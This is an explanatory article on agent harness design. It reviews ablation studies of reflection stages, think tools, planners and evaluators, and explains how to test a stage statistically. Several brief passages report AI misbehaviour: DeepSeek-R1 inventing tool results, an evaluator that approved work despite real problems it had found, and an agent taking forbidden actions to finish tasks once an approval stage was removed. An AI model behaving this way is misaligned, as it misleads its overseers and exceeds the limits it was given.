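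The models trained on the most reflective set still scored 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. Reinforcement learning similarly raised two other models' first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while reflection added 0.3 and 0.1. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective text shows a model several ways to solve the same problem.

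Accuracy changed little, by at most 1.7 points, when the researchers varied from none to all the share of training examples whose reflections made a real correction. Luo and colleagues had more success teaching command-line agents to check and repair their work, but those agents could run commands and see the results.

A model may be able to learn from reflective text and later do without much of the reflection. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) mapped which steps in a solution depended on which, then deleted review steps that came near the end or that few later steps depended on. They trained two small reasoning models on the shortened solutions, then trained them further with rewards for short, correct ones. The 7B model used 43% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. The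 1.5B model also improved on average, but its score on one of the hardest tests, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, fell from 30.8% to 26.7%.

A reflection stage in a harness doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't provide the training benefit and can help only by improving the current answer. In these maths experiments, the model received no new information while it was thinking, whereas an agent gets new information after each tool call.

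### A place to think between tool calls

In 2025, Anthropic's *The "think" tool* described a tool that lets a model record a thought. The harness adds the thought to the log and returns no new information. Claude already had extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before a response, but at the time this happened before the model saw any tool results. The new tool let it stop and think about a result before its next action.

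Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The table gives the success rate for a single attempt and the chance that five separate attempts at the same task all succeed.

| | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all five | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
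| "Think" tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| "Think" tool and optimised prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | – | – |

These figures come from Anthropic's tables. Its text gives 57.0% for the best airline version and 37.0% for the baseline, without explaining the difference.

On the airline tasks, the tool alone added 7.2 points and the prompt added another 18.0, so about 70% of the gain came with the prompt. The prompt told Claude to list the rules that applied, look for missing information, and check both the planned action and the tool results. It also included worked examples, such as how to calculate baggage fees for each class of member. Anthropic did not report testing the same prompt with extended thinking or with no thinking, so the instructions alone might have produced much of the gain, as they did when Huang and colleagues moved Self-Refine's fuller instructions into the first prompt.

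The tool alone also did not improve the chance of succeeding five times in a row on airline tasks. The airline results are imprecise because the set is small and nearly half its tasks are faulty. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, some answer keys require actions that the airline's policy forbids, so a model that checks the rules carefully could lose points. On SWE-bench, a similar tool improved performance by an average of 1.6%.

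Anthropic later added a note to the page recommending extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases. According to the note, extended thinking has improved and now offers similar benefits with better integration and performance. Anthropic included no new figures, but the advice makes sense if the tool and the model's own thinking do much the same job.

A thinking stage should matter more to a model that does no thinking of its own. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 puzzles with its thinking mode off. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Some agents in the harness look for patterns and others write programs, which are tested on the example grids. The harness solved 57.5% of the puzzles, with two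 submissions allowed for each.

Removing the program writers' "think" tool lowered the score by 5.75 points. Removing the revision stage lowered it by only 0.75 points, although that stage showed the agent which cells its program had got wrong. Many agents had misunderstood the pattern and kept editing programs based on that misunderstanding. When Moghe and Chin let the program writers request a new search for patterns, the harness solved 67.25% of tasks. They did not repeat the tests with thinking switched on, so the 5.75-point drop may not carry over to a reasoning model.

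### Reasoning models in older loops

ReAct and Reflexion date from before reasoning models, so parts of them may now be redundant. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested this with three ordinary models and five reasoning models, in a framework they call LaRMA. In one experiment they removed the written thoughts from ReAct, so that the model only named its next action. Each type of task had 55 examples. Converted from percentages, the changes in the number of tasks solved were:

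| | Household tasks | Web shopping | Trivia with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4 | +4 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −6 | +9 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | +3 | +7 | +7 |

If a reasoning model's own thinking made the written thoughts redundant, removing them should have made little difference to Claude 3.7 or DeepSeek-R1. Instead, Claude 3.7 improved on all three types of task, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on all three. Many of these changes could be due to chance, since they amount to a few tasks each. By contrast, the two ordinary models both did worse without written thoughts on household tasks, which require keeping track of objects and subgoals, and better on web shopping and trivia.

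With Reflexion, the stronger reasoning models came close to their best scores after one or two rounds, while the ordinary models often needed four or five. Zhou, Tie and colleagues suggest that Reflexion's reviews may overlap with the models' own reasoning. They also say that reasoning models gained less from Reflexion, but their results only partly support this. Averaged over nine types of task, Reflexion scored 13.2 points higher than ReAct for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.3 points higher for GPT-4o. The gain was 9.0 points for Claude 3.7 and 15.4 for Llama. The reasoning models had less room to improve on the planning tasks, where they started above 90% in some cases. Reflexion also supplies feedback, so the gains don't measure how well models review their work unaided.

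Reflexion didn't fix one of the reasoning models' worst faults. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 16.2% on a test of calling tools correctly, both with and without Reflexion, apparently because it invented tool results. Reasoning models also planned several actions at once and made up the results instead of waiting for them. A harness can prevent this by stopping the model after each tool request and inserting the real result.

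Reflection by a different model sometimes supplied reasoning the acting model lacked. When writing plans, Llama scored 50.9% when it reflected on its own attempts and 78.2% when DeepSeek-R1 reflected on them. GPT-4o did not improve with the same help, going from 36.4% to 34.5%.

### Planning outside the model

A program can sometimes do the planning that a reasoning model would otherwise do in its thinking. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built a harness for a version of the game Battleship. The player has 40 shots to find ships on an 8 × 8 board and can ask up to 15 questions about where they are, but some of the information is wrong. The simplest version of the harness estimates where the ships could be and fires at the most likely square, and later versions add stages. The researchers also had language models play without the harness.

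| Version | Games won, of 54 | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 27 | 0 |
| With planning | 40 | 11.9 |
| With reflection installed but switched off | 31 | 8.0 |
| With reflection on | 30 | 8.0 |
| With revisions by a language model | 29 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 16 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 42 | 14.2 |

The planning stage simulates possible shots and questions, then picks whichever should narrow down the ships' positions the most. Adding this stage, which doesn't call a language model, led to 13 more wins. Part of this gain may come from asking questions rather than from planning, because the simplest version couldn't ask questions and every version that asked them also used planning.

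The reflection stage is also an ordinary program. It switches to a different strategy when the harness's predictions have been poor for several turns and a simulation favours the change. This led to a net loss of one game. Jung and Son argue that it helped on some boards and hurt on others, and that it needs better rules for when to switch. The evidence for this is weak. They played each board only three times, and their breakdown covers 12 of the 18 boards, chosen from lists of the best and worst results, so chance alone could produce a similar spread.

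In the last version of the harness, a small language model could write the revision. It did so on 4.3% of turns, and that version lost one more game. The larger drop, from 40 wins to 31, came before any reflection. Installing the reflection stage had also changed the rules for asking questions, so comparing the two versions is not a fair test of reflection.

On its own, GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, won about as many Battleship games as the planning program did without a model. Either approach can apparently supply the planning the game needs. But nobody gave GPT-5 mini the planning program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two together would do better than either alone. Jung and Son also acknowledge that Battleship suits programmed search unusually well.

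A separate planning stage can even remove useful information if it keeps the model from seeing real results. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, another reasoning model, on 24 tasks that required tools from several sources. In one version, a ReAct agent read the result of each tool call before taking its next step. In another, the model first planned all its calls using results simulated by a language model, then carried out the plan without revising it.

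The planning version chose tools and inputs better, scoring between 42.8% and 59.5% depending on the simulator, compared with 36.4% for ReAct. But it scored only between 31.4% and 38.5% for fulfilling the task, compared with 46.8% for ReAct. The ReAct agent made more failed calls, but it could see the failures and try again. It also used the fewest tokens. Ganapavarapu and Patel report a better overall score for planning because their average gives the choice of tools as much weight as completing the task. A developer who mainly wants finished tasks would prefer ReAct.

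### Taking an application builder apart

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. It is a more practical test because its developer removed parts of the working system as the models improved. InfoQ (2026) identifies the developer as Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. Anthropic's article, *Harness design for long-running application development*, compares the first version of the system with a single agent. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games.

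The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, but its game did not respond to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and its game worked, with some minor flaws. Because the harness used more than twenty times the budget, the comparison can't show which stage helped, or whether the single agent would have fixed the controls if it had kept working.

Rajasekaran first cut the harness back radically. The results got worse, and he had trouble telling which missing part was responsible, so he began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work.

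Rajasekaran removed the sprints first. In the original harness, the generator built one feature at a time, and the evaluator tested each before the next began. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours without this division. Rajasekaran had already dropped context restarts for a similar reason. An older harness had restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a written handover because the model tended to finish early as it neared its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this.

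The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started building from the one-line request and produced an application with fewer features. It mainly defines what to build and leaves the technical details to the generator. A model can plan its own work well and still build something smaller than the user had in mind.

Anthropic also kept the evaluator, but had it test the application after a full build instead of after every sprint. Anthropic found that the evaluator was unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but still caught real faults in work near the limit of the model's ability. In a music-production program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button didn't record anything. It found these faults by operating the program, which gave it evidence that the generator couldn't get by thinking alone.

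Even so, the evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs it identified real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its prompt several times before its verdicts seemed reasonable.

The music program took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Planner | $0.46 |
| First build | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | $3.24 |
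| Second build | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | $3.09 |
| Third build | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost only $10.39, but they led to two more rounds of building. A developer who stopped after the first build would save the cost of the evaluations and the extra building, which was $53.16, or 43% of the total.

These results come from a few runs, and the person who built the harness judged them. The sprints were also removed when the model changed, and the article reports no run of Opus 4.6 with sprints. The results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 can manage without sprints, but they don't show whether sprints would still have improved the result.

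### Later models in 2026

Two ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time) from October 2026 used recent models. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 241 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. For each part of the harness, it counted the tasks containing the kind of error that part was meant to prevent.

| Part removed | Tasks with the error, full harness | Tasks with the error, part removed |
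|---|---|---|
| Library of written skills | 4 | 28 |
| Checks before each action | 0 | 30 |
| Memory of earlier observations | 14 | 48 |

These parts mostly give the model information or block bad actions, and more thinking might not replace that. The checks, for example, stop the agent from repeating an action that has had no effect. When the researchers removed the checks, 16 more tasks ended in a fatal mistake. But counting only the error a part was designed to stop makes the part look good and can miss new errors it causes. The researchers also ran each reduced harness only once.

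*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) tested an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash with and without a stage that approves the agent's code before it runs. Removing the stage didn't change how many tasks the agent completed, but the agent broke the rules more often, sometimes taking a forbidden action to finish a task. Measuring only completed tasks would therefore have made a useful safeguard look unnecessary. The most damaging change was removing the stored rules about side effects, which the agent couldn't learn from its tools' replies.

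### How to test a stage

Suppose a developer has a bug-fixing agent and wants to know whether its reflection stage is worth keeping. Before running anything, the developer should decide what counts as success, including avoiding any harm the stage is meant to prevent. It also helps to run the unchanged harness twice on the same tasks. The agent will fix some bugs in only one of the two runs, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

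The next step is to remove the stage and nothing else. This can be difficult, as the change to the question rules in Battleship shows. Instructions elsewhere in the prompt may still refer to the missing stage, and an incomplete plan can do more harm than no plan. Two stages may also overlap. If an evaluator and a set of tests would both catch the same bug, removing either one will seem harmless, so the developer should also try removing both.

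The version without the stage should then receive the same total computation. If reflection costs 30 cents a bug, those 30 cents could go toward a higher thinking limit, or toward a second attempt, using the project's tests to choose between the two. Otherwise the comparison may only show that more computation helps. Moghe and Chin's improved harness cost $0.62 a puzzle, compared with $0.25 for the original, and they did not test the original with enough pattern searches to cost the same. Their results do suggest that simply sampling more programs would have added little.

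The developer should run both versions on the same bugs and count the changes in each direction. Let *n* be the number of bugs, *b* the number fixed only with the stage, and *c* the number fixed only without it. The gain and its approximate standard error are

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gain. In both of these invented cases, the agent fixes 130 of 200 bugs with the stage and 120 without it:

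| | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed only with the stage | 12 | 30 |
| Fixed only without it | 2 | 20 |
| Gain | 5 points | 5 points |
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 8.6 points | −1.9 to 11.9 points |

The stage probably helps in the first case but may do nothing in the second. In the second case, chance will explain some of the 20 bugs that the agent fixed only without the stage, but the review may have spoiled correct fixes for others. For a final reflection stage, the developer can check this by saving each fix before the review and testing it both before and after. This counts repairs and damage within the same run, so differences between runs don't affect the numbers used in the break-even rule.

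One run of each version is rarely enough. After 18 games of Battleship, the harness that let a language model write revisions had won 61% of its games, compared with 50% for the version in which the model was never used. After 54 games, the first had won 54% and the second 57%. *Vestrum* (2026), which automatically searches for improvements to a harness, reports a similar problem. In one reduced version of the search, three of the gains on a development task did not recur in the next run. If a developer repeats the runs, the formula needs adjusting, because five attempts at one bug provide less information than single attempts at five different bugs. A simple adjustment is to average the results for each bug, then compare those averages.

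The developer should repeat the test with each new model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives the same advice, because a single upgrade can make a stage unnecessary, as happened with the sprints. The developer should also add harder bugs as the agent improves. If the new model fixes nearly every bug in the old set without help, no stage will appear to add much, even one that would catch mistakes on harder work.
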